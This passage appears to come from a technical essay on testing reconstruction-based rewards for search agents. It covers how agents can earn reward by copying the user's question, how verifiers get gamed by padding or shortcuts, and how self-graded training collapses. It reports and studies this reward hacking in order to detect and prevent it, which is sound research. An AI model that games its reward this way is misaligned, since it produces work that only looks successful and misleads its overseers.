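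On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the method raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 38.4% to 42.0%. On AndroidWorld, which tests phone tasks, the rate rose from 33.5% to 39.2%. It is less clear how much the cycle reward itself contributed. When Ying and colleagues removed it for a weaker model, the success rate fell from 5.95% to 5.35% on OSWorld, a difference of about two tasks, and from 21.1% to 19.7% on AndroidWorld. Removing the rules that discard repetitive or broken trajectories lowered the two rates much more, to 2.1% and 10.9%.

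Ying and colleagues also checked the reward by hand on 150 samples at each stage of training. It was correct 74.5% of the time early on and 92.5% at the end, which is encouraging for a system in which one model acts, infers the goal and judges the match. The actions are not masked, though, so an agent that typed the instruction into a search box would make its goal easy to infer whatever it did next. This is less of a danger than in Cycle-Consistent Search because the reward is used only to select among trajectories.

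For questions about images, *R-C2*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, starts the loop from an answer. The model infers a question that fits the answer, switches between the image and a text version of the same content, and answers the question. The reward depends on whether the two answers agree. This tests whether the model treats both versions alike, and it too needs no known correct answers.

*Dr. Free* (2026) addresses shortcuts in agents that write their own practice questions. A question earns credit only if the full evidence makes its answer more probable than the best shortcut does. For a question that needs one search, the shortcut is answering from memory.

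A designer could try the same idea on a reconstruction reward by subtracting the similarity that the reconstructor reaches when given only the masked queries. This baseline would vary between trajectories, so GRPO would not cancel it. A query that copied the whole question would lose much of its reward, because the reconstructor could recover most of the question without any results. However, good queries also reveal part of the question, so they would lose some reward too. The method would also need a second call to the reconstructor for every trajectory.

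## Testing whether the reward still leaks

An and colleagues tested their filter by training agents with and without it and comparing how many questions the agents answered correctly. The agent trained with the filtered reward did best. The comparison does not show how often a copied question still earns a high reward, but a designer can measure that directly, usually without a training run.

### The ablation

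An and colleagues trained four agents whose rewards differed only in what the reconstructor could read. Researchers call such an experiment an ablation. The full method's scores are identical to those in the main Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct results, so the ablation evidently used that model. The first row shows the same model without training, prompted to search with Search-o1:

| What the reconstructor reads | General questions | Multi-hop questions | All seven sets |
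|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 0.568 | 0.425 | 0.486 |
| Queries, results and final response | 0.723 | 0.439 | 0.561 |
| Queries and results | 0.710 | 0.422 | 0.545 |
| Results only | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.584 |
| Masked queries and results | 0.744 | 0.503 | 0.606 |

Masking the names in the queries raised the overall average from 0.545 to 0.606. This gain of 0.061 is much larger than the typical difference of about 0.011 between two runs of one method, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

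The multi-hop scores are the clearest sign of a leak. The agent trained with unmasked queries and results did no better on these questions than the untrained model, although it improved a lot on general ones. One would expect this if the reward had taught it to send the user's question to the search engine, which is often enough for a general question, but not to make follow-up searches.

Other scores don't fit the idea that every leaking channel makes the agent worse. Adding the final response gave the reconstructor another place to find copied words, yet the average score rose from 0.545 to 0.561. That gap is small enough to be chance, and six questions in Bamboogle, the smallest test set, account for almost half of it. But this is the only comparison in the ablation that isolates the final response. An and colleagues did not test masked queries together with the response, so they have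 no evidence that removing the response helps once the names are masked.

The agent trained on results alone also fits the theory poorly. It got about two thirds of the improvement that masking brought, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it beat the full method by 0.588 to 0.567. An and colleagues attribute the full method's overall lead of 0.022 to the structure that masked queries preserve, but more than half of that lead comes from Bamboogle, where the full method answered 11 more of the 125 questions correctly. The evidence for hiding the agent's words is therefore stronger than the evidence for masking queries instead of deleting them.

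Final accuracy is also an indirect measure of leakage. An agent could score badly because it learned to copy, or because the reconstructor recovered almost every question from the unmasked queries, which would give good and bad searches nearly the same reward. In the second case, GRPO would magnify the tiny remaining differences, and the agent would mostly learn from noise. Either the number of copied queries in each agent's runs or the number of searches per question would distinguish the two explanations. An and colleagues plot the number of searches during training for the main methods but not for the ablation.

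A good score does not rule out a leak either. The agent that scored 0.606 may still have earned some of its reward by copying, and might have scored higher if it had not copied.

### Two searches that earned low rewards

An and colleagues also describe two failed searches that received low rewards. The first, which they call an "information void", is the search for the composer of *Wenji*. Its results never named the piece.

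They call the second "shallow depth". This is the search for the county of a village on the Isis River. The last result gave a distance of 442.4 km from Hobart, or about 275 miles. The question had said 75 miles, which suggests that Hobart was the wrong city. The agent stopped after this result without looking for a county. None of its queries mentions a county or the 75 miles, so a reader of the run would have trouble recovering either.

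The *Wenji* run and the high-reward run about the two scientists both began with a copy of the user's question. Only the run about the scientists found the missing names, and it received the higher reward. The mask can therefore work as intended on a copied question.

An and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, and they give neither the numerical rewards nor the reconstructor's questions. More importantly, a leak would appear as a bad search with a high reward, so examples of bad searches with low rewards can't show how common leaks are. Reading a random sample of high-reward runs would be a better check. Even if all 50 runs in a sample were good searches, the usual 95% confidence interval would mean that up to 7% of high-reward runs could still be bad.

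### An audit that predicted where a reward would leak

Research on programming offers a good example of how to test a reward before training. A model learning to program is usually rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, and a weak set lets some wrong programs through. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured where wrong programs would pass and then trained models to check the prediction.

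The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, supplies about a hundred more tests per problem. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and defined the task's leakiness as

$$\text{leakiness} = \frac{\text{programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones}}{\text{programs that pass the original tests}}$$

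If eight programs pass the original tests and two of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 25%.

Zhang then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with the original tests as the reward, and repeated this with five random seeds. The leakier a task was in the audit, the more often training tended to reward programs that failed the extra tests. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.80 for this model and 0.81 and 0.70 for models from two other families. On the 77 tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang had preregistered these analyses, committing to them in writing before collecting the data.

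The audit missed some leaky tasks. Even if none of a task's four passing programs failed the extra tests, its true leakiness could still have been 60%, and programs written during training later revealed leaks in 74 tasks that had looked clean. Failing the extra tests also did not always mean that a program was wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and confirmed only about 48% to be wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

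The leak did little measurable harm. A model trained on the extra tests instead of the weak ones scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and these programs continued to pass the weak tests at about the same rate.

This reassuring result may not carry over to copying. In Zhang's study, each weak set of tests accepted wrong programs for its own task, whereas repeating the question could earn reward on thousands of questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this difference by training a very small model on 64 multiplication problems. The reward accepted one wrong answer for each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the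 model's rewarded answers were wrong. With GRPO, that share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64.

This happens because all the problems update the same parameters. Each problem where the reward accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more probable on every problem, and each problem where the reward rejects it makes it less probable. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in the model beforehand, and copying a question is a behavior rather than one fixed string, so their numbers don't give a precise estimate for search. But the experiment is a good reason to test one cheating strategy across many questions, and also to count how often the reward is wrong.

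### Testing the filter without training

The tests below are proposals, some adapted from other fields, and An and colleagues did not report any of them. A designer can run them on trajectories from an untrained agent or from any training checkpoint.

The easiest test is to count the word sequences that the question and the filtered queries share. The Burj Khalifa question contains 13 sequences of four words. If the agent sends the whole question as one query, nine (69%) remain after masking. The three masked queries from the complete run contain only three of the 13 (23%). A sensible query often resembles the question, so a high count does not prove that the reward is wrong. A steady rise from one stage of training to the next would be more worrying. The count does not detect leaks through synonyms, translations or other codes.

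A second test gives the reconstructor the masked queries without the search results. An and colleagues' instructions would make it refuse, so the test needs instructions that ask for a best guess. If the guesses are nearly as close to the original questions as the normal reconstructions are, the search results contribute little to the reward.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), a method for judging explanations of a model's answers, similarly tests whether a reader can predict the answer from the explanation alone. It estimates that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, so it does not treat a leak as proof of a bad explanation. It measures how much the explanation helps separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then averages the two figures. A designer could likewise group search runs by whether the queries alone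 reveal the question, and measure how much the search results add in each group.

A high score from the queries alone suggests that the reconstructor might be ignoring the results, but doesn't prove it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models often used the full input even when part of it was enough to guess the answer.

A low score doesn't prove that the filter works, either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset of sentence pairs with a code word in each sentence. The two words together always revealed the correct label, but neither did alone. They found a milder case in a real dataset, where a model that read only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding a single noun from the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although the noun looked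 useless to a person. A copied question can leak in the same way, because the masked query and the results each supply only part of it.

The third test keeps the masked queries but replaces their results with those from another question. If the new results are about an unrelated subject, the reconstructor should refuse. Results from a similar question make a harder test. For example, if the masked queries are about the architect of a [LOC] and the results describe the Shanghai Tower, a reconstructor that still writes "Burj Khalifa" must have got the name from somewhere other than the results.

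A variation is to replace every name in the question and the results with an invented one. Reconstructing the question takes the same work, but the reconstructor can no longer fill in names from memory. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) used a related idea on puzzles in which a model must infer a general rule from examples. Some models passed by listing the examples instead of finding the rule. Scoring the same outputs on an altered puzzle with the same structure revealed this shortcut, and a model whose training reward used the altered puzzles did not learn it.

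These three tests measure how much of the question leaks, but a leak that is equal in every run cancels out under GRPO. A test therefore shows that the filter fails only if cheating runs score higher than honest ones.

### Planting a copied question

The most direct test is to write the cheat by hand. For each of 200 multi-hop questions, the tester writes a run that sends the whole question to the search engine as its only query and then stops. If the answer appears in the results, one search was enough, so the tester replaces that question. The tester then groups each planted run with four of the agent's own runs for the same question, filters and scores all five as usual, and calculates the advantages.

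Suppose the test gives these results, which are invented:

| What the reconstructor does with the planted run | Questions | Average advantage of the planted run |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "N/A" | 120 | −1.6 |
| Recovers the question | 80 | +1.1 |

The average advantage over all 200 questions is

$$\frac{120 \times (-1.6) + 80 \times 1.1}{200} = -0.52$$

Training on these groups would make the cheat less common overall, so the filter passes. If the reconstructor had recovered 140 of the questions instead of 80, with the same two advantages, the average would be +0.29 and the filter would fail, because training would make the agent more likely to copy the question and stop. The average is zero when 59% of the questions are recovered, and the filter fails if the average is above zero.

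An average below zero is weaker evidence that the filter works, because the 80 successful copies might nearly all concern famous buildings and people. An agent could then learn to copy those questions and search properly for the rest. The average should therefore be calculated separately for famous and obscure subjects, and for questions with and without names. A clearly positive average in any large group that the agent could recognise would show that the filter fails for those questions.

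The test is also worth repeating with a reconstructor that must always guess. If far more copies then succeed, most of the protection comes from the instruction to refuse, not the mask. That would matter to anyone planning to use a cheaper reconstructor, which might follow the instruction less reliably.

### Comparing rewards with correct answers

Planted copies test only cheats that the designer has thought of. A small sample of runs with known outcomes can reveal others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures a reward's "selection error", which is how often it scores the worse of two outputs higher, with a tie counting as half an error. For a search agent, each pair would be a successful and a failed run for the same question. If the reward scores the failed run higher in 30 of 200 pairs and ties in 20, the selection error is $(30 + 10)/200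 = 0.20$. Choosing at random would give a selection error of 0.5.

Arunkumar and colleagues used a task where they could calculate the true quality of every output. A model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the facts that decided it. One of their rewards checked whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalise unnecessary ones. That reward's selection error before training was 0.208. During training, the model learned to name more facts, with the average rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run. Its reward on new policies reached 0.940, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The same model reached a true quality of 0.838 when trained on the exact measure of quality.

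This padding resembles a copied question, since in both cases the model gains by adding text that the reward doesn't penalise. The study also found that a reward can score quality very inaccurately and still be safe to train on. One reward based on an outdated policy scored explanations far too low, but it ranked them nearly correctly and did no measurable harm.

For the same selection error, rewards that overrated outputs did more damage than rewards that underrated them. A selection error can indicate a problem, but the size of the damage was much harder to predict. The reward that ignored unnecessary facts lowered the model's true quality by 0.218 in the original experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated them with other software and settings.

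An and colleagues could have run this test on Cycle-Consistent Search without new labels by comparing the rewards with the correct answers stored in their training sets. In a field without stored answers, someone would have to judge the runs by hand. With 200 pairs from 200 different questions, an estimate of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.06, precise enough to detect a seriously flawed reward. The judge should also record whether the search results support the answer, in case the agent answered from memory. Reading the pairs that the reward got wrong may show what the failed runs have in common.

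### Watching for a leak during training

An agent changes as it trains, so it may find a cheat that appeared in no earlier sample. The usual warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) saw this when they trained a small model on TTRL's majority-vote reward. Its accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks at first matched or exceeded that of a model trained with correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

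He et al. put reconstruction rewards such as DuPO's in a separate category, because the original input gives them a reference outside the model. These rewards may not collapse in the same way. But An et al. trained for only 300 steps, so their results can't rule out a failure that appears later.

A small trial run may also miss the leak. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) reports that models trained on their own majority vote collapse only when training covers many problems. In an experiment with a small transformer, the collapse grew with the size of the training set and disappeared when Ding removed the component the problems shared. If copying spreads similarly, a trial on a few dozen questions could look safe when a full run would not be.

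A designer should therefore record accuracy on held-out questions throughout training. An and colleagues plot the reward and the number of searches during training, but not accuracy. If the reward and accuracy diverge, the share of refusals and the overlap between queries and questions would help explain why. If the reward and the overlap rise together while the agent makes fewer searches, it is probably learning to copy. If the reward rises and accuracy stalls without these changes, the agent may be searching better but still writing poor answers.

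A designer needs to audit the reward before training and keep checking it afterwards. In Zhang's study, the share of reward that went to programs that failed the extra tests was near its long-run level within the first few steps and stayed roughly flat, so watching for a change would not have revealed the leak. A graph of reward and accuracy would have shown both improving. The audit before training found this leak, but only later checks would find a cheat that the agent discovers at step 500.

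Labels collected for these checks can also help repair the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used correctness labels for some of a model's outputs to adjust the training updates. Without the adjustment, the model's reward rose while its correctness fell. Correctness rose again when the adjustment was used. This method needs some correct answers, which a reconstruction reward is meant to do without, but far fewer than labelling every training question would.

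## What a high reward does not show about the answer

Even if the filter worked perfectly, so that the reconstructor could recover a question only from a genuine search, a high reward would not show that the agent had found the answer or reported it correctly. The reward depends only on the question and the search.

### Recovering a question without its answer

Take the complete Burj Khalifa run and change only the last search result, so that the page about Chicago doesn't give the population:

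| Masked query | Search result |
|---|---|
| Who is the architect of the [LOC]? | Adrian Smith is the chief architect who designed the Burj Khalifa |
| Where was [PER] born? | Adrian Smith was born in Chicago |
| What is the population of [LOC]? | Chicago, on Lake Michigan, is known for its early skyscrapers |

All the names are in the results, and the word "population" is in the last query, so a reader can write out the user's question exactly even though no page contains the figure. Gemini might still output "N/A", because the results must satisfy the intent of the queries, but its instructions don't directly tell it to check whether the results contain an answer.

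Training reduces $H(Q \mid \mathcal{T})$, the uncertainty about the question $Q$ for someone who has read the trajectory $\mathcal{T}$. The user needs a low $H(Y \mid Q, \mathcal{T})$, the uncertainty about the correct answer $Y$ for someone who also knows the question. In this run, $H(Q \mid \mathcal{T})$ is zero. If the population could be any of eight equally likely figures, $H(Y \mid Q, \mathcal{T})$ is still 3 bits, as it was before the search. Finding the right figure would remove those 3 bits without making the question any easier to recover.

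A wrong figure would not lower the reward. If the question asks for Chicago's current population, a page with the 1950 figure, about 3.6 million, reveals the question as well as a page with the current figure does.

### The unscored final response

An and colleagues leave the final response out of the reward, so the answers "about 2.7 million" and "about 12,000" receive the same reward after the same three searches. A single update can make either answer more probable.

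Over many updates, these effects largely cancel out. Let $h$ be the question and the searches, $y$ a possible response, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ its probability. The advantage $A$ depends on the searches but not on $y$, so the average push on the response is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid h) \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid h) = A \, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid h) = 0$$

The sum on the right is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The reward therefore doesn't systematically train the agent to answer either correctly or wrongly. The cancellation is only approximate, because with five attempts per question some wrong answers gain by chance. Dividing each update by the number of tokens also slightly favours short responses after good searches and long ones after bad searches.

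Unlike exact matching, this neutral reward does not encourage the agent to guess, though it gives the agent no reason to admit failure either. Exact matching gives zero to both a wrong answer and an admission that the agent found nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with exact matching and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted from the document collection. The share of questions it declined to answer fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps.

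### Whether better evidence is enough

An agent that finds the right pages usually gives the right answer, so rewarding the search may be enough. An and colleagues' main results support this, since their agents were about as accurate as agents trained with correct answers.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (*Beyond Outcome Rewards*, 2026) examined the link between evidence and answers more closely. They built 14,000 training questions and recorded which passages each step required. They rewarded one agent only for the quality of its answers, and another also for queries that found the required passages. On 1,200 separate questions, the extra reward raised the average share of evidence found from 27.5% to 32.0%. On seven public test sets, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 51.3 to 54.3.

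Both agents answered better when they found more of the evidence. But when they had found the same share of it, the agent with extra credit didn't answer consistently better than the other. The credit seems to have helped the agent find evidence but not use it. Both agents were also rewarded for correct answers. Cycle-Consistent Search lacks that reward, so its agents may use their evidence less well.

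An agent can also find the right page and still answer wrongly when sources disagree. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the document collection and looked at questions agents had previously answered correctly. Agents switched to the false claim in 70% to 85% of cases when they did not retrieve the original evidence, and in 25% to 34% when they did.

The argument from better evidence is therefore strongest for questions like those An and colleagues tested, where the answer is a short fact that a model can read off a page. It is weaker where the agent has to weigh conflicting sources or work out the answer from them.

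### Good searches that earn too little

The reward can also be too low. Suppose the agent doesn't need to look up who designed the Burj Khalifa (Adrian Smith) or where he came from (Chicago), so it searches only for Chicago's current population. It gives the right answer after one search, but the reconstructor will probably write "What is the population of Chicago?" The run then scores lower than one that includes the two unnecessary searches. If the agent answers entirely from memory, the reconstructor has nothing to read.

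A designer may want the reward to favour searching over answering from memory, since a model's memory can be wrong or out of date. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, discards questions that the model can answer without tools in any of eight attempts, which removes about a quarter of its search questions. It also gives no positive reward to a run with fewer than two successful tool calls. But as models learn more facts, a reconstruction reward will more often favour searches they don't need. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory when the search tool refused to return results.

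Good searches also earn too little when the question has a false premise, because Gemini should then output "N/A". *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) includes the example "How many eggs do tigers lay?" An attempt that finds a children's story about tiger eggs could earn more than one that finds that tigers give birth to live cubs.

Searching already makes models worse at rejecting questions with false premises. Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search tool. On average, the models correctly declined to answer 69.6% of these questions without search and 60.7% with it. On similar questions with real answers, search raised accuracy from 50.8% to 65.3%.

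### Tasks where many instructions fit the result

An and colleagues developed their method for question answering that depends on factual knowledge, where a search often reveals what the user wanted. They leave other agent tasks to future work.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Chicago on Friday, and the website lists that flight first, so the agent books it immediately. The record of that run would also fit "book the 9:40 flight" or "book a morning flight", so a correct booking could earn a mediocre reward. *HATS* (2026), which turns recorded runs of screen-using agents into written instructions, has a separate step to detect ambiguous actions.

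Checking the result of such a task is usually more direct. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) assembled 321 recorded desktop runs for testing reward methods. The failures in those runs include wrong settings, and results that look right on screen but don't match the computer's actual state. For the flight, a program could compare the booking with the fares on offer.

Code can be ambiguous in the same way as a mathematics answer that fits several problems. A function that sorts names could correctly answer a request about a guest list or a class register. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) suggests that most programming requests are probably also inexact, meaning that several outputs would be correct. For such requests, running a correct program and then a correct inverse may not return the original input.

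A wrong answer can also earn a high reward. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which trains models to design computer hardware, gives the example of a model that designs an adder when asked for a multiplier. If a second model describes the adder as a multiplier, the reconstruction matches the original request even though the circuit is wrong. A fixed reconstructor would expose the error only if it didn't also mistake the adder for a multiplier. Running the circuit on a few numbers would expose it in either case.

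### Adding a check on the answer

A small number of correct answers may help training considerably. *TraPO* (2025) trained reasoning models with correct answers for 10% of the labelled data and a majority vote for the rest, and came close to the results of full supervision. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also considers which questions are most worth labelling. A search designer could reward correctness on questions with known answers and reconstruction on the others. GRPO only compares attempts at the same question, so the two rewards would not need the same scale.

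A judge could instead check whether the response answers the question and whether the search results support it. If the reconstruction reward were multiplied by the judge's verdict of 0 or 1, "about 2.7 million" would keep its full reward and "about 12,000" would get zero. An and colleagues did not try this combination. With the 32-billion-parameter model, their rubric judge, which does read the response, beat the reconstruction reward on four of the seven test sets and tied on a fifth.

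A judge can't recognise a false page if it sees only the search results, and the agent may learn to exploit the judge. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that training without a verifiable reward sometimes collapsed, and that adding one avoided the collapse.

The check should also give the agent a reason to admit that it found nothing. In a slightly simplified version of Yang and colleagues' reward, a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. If the agent's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile when

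$$p - (1 - p)\lambda > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Yang and colleagues added a bonus for finding the right pages, which doesn't change this threshold because the agent gets the bonus whether it answers or declines. A reconstruction reward would leave the threshold unchanged for the same reason.

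However, ordinary GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If one attempt declines and four give wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempt that declines an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5, for every positive $\lambda$. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation.

With two rewards, a designer also has to decide which words each one affects. Huang and colleagues got an average F1 of 54.3 when they applied the credit for evidence only to the queries that found it, and 52.6 when they added it to the reward for the whole trajectory. Similarly, the check on the answer could apply to everything the agent writes, and the reconstruction reward only to queries, so that it doesn't reinforce wrong answers by chance. Zhao and colleagues, who compared training methods for search agents, warn that credit for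 individual steps can over-correct an agent's behaviour.

### Starting from a known answer

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, reverse the order and start from an answer. One model both writes questions and solves them:

1. The model receives an answer, such as a person's name. It searches for related facts and writes a question that should lead to that answer.
2. The model then tries to answer the question from the pages it has just found, mixed with four unrelated ones, without searching. The software discards the question if the original answer doesn't come back.
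3. The model makes five new attempts at the question, this time by searching for itself.
4. A judge model compares each attempt with the original answer. A correct attempt earns 1, and the question earns the share of attempts that failed, so the model learns to write harder questions.

This is also a loop, but it goes from answer to question and back to answer. The reward therefore depends on the final response being right. Lu and colleagues tested the method on samples from the same seven test sets that An and colleagues used, with a different judge, so the two groups' scores are not comparable:

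| Starting model | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 |

With the check in step 2, the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent scored 60.0% on general questions and 41.6% on multi-hop ones. Without it, the scores fell to 49.5% and 36.7%. Training only the solver, with a fixed question writer, raised the model's overall average to 44.2%, compared with 49.5% when both were trained.

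Some bad questions still pass the check. In one example, the answer was Otis Williams and the model wrote the question "Temptations singer". The question passed because the pages the model had found were mostly about Williams. When the model later did its own search, one attempt answered David Ruffin, who also sang with the group, and this counted as wrong.

The method also needs a supply of answers. Lu and colleagues took 50,000 from public training sets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but didn't use the accompanying questions. A list of names and dates is much easier to collect than matched questions and answers. The agent practises on model-written questions, which may differ from those that users ask.

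### How errors compound when a model grades itself

In Search Self-play, the model that checks the questions changes during training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the risks of this in a simpler setting, where a model grades its own answers, trains on the grades, and then grades the next round.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safely and used GPT-5 as the standard for correct grades. In the first round only, they deliberately changed some of the grades. After that round, one copy of the experiment continued with the updated model as judge, and the other used a frozen copy of the original model. This table gives the change in the share of good answers over the next two rounds, in percentage points:

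| First-round grades that were correct | Updated judge | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

When 72.1% of the grades were correct, the first round lowered the share of good answers by only about half a point, so nearly all the damage came later. The same parameters produce the answers and the grades, so training on bad grades can make the model worse at grading, which leads to more bad grades. With the original grades, 84.8% of which were correct, the share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%.

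Cycle-Consistent Search doesn't have this feedback loop, because Gemini and the embedding model stay frozen. Their errors can still mislead the agent, but training the agent does not make them worse judges. The checker in Search Self-play does change, but stored answers limit how far it can drift. An agent that graded its own final responses without stored answers would have neither a frozen judge nor that limit, so a designer who adds a judge to a reconstruction reward should keep the judge frozen.
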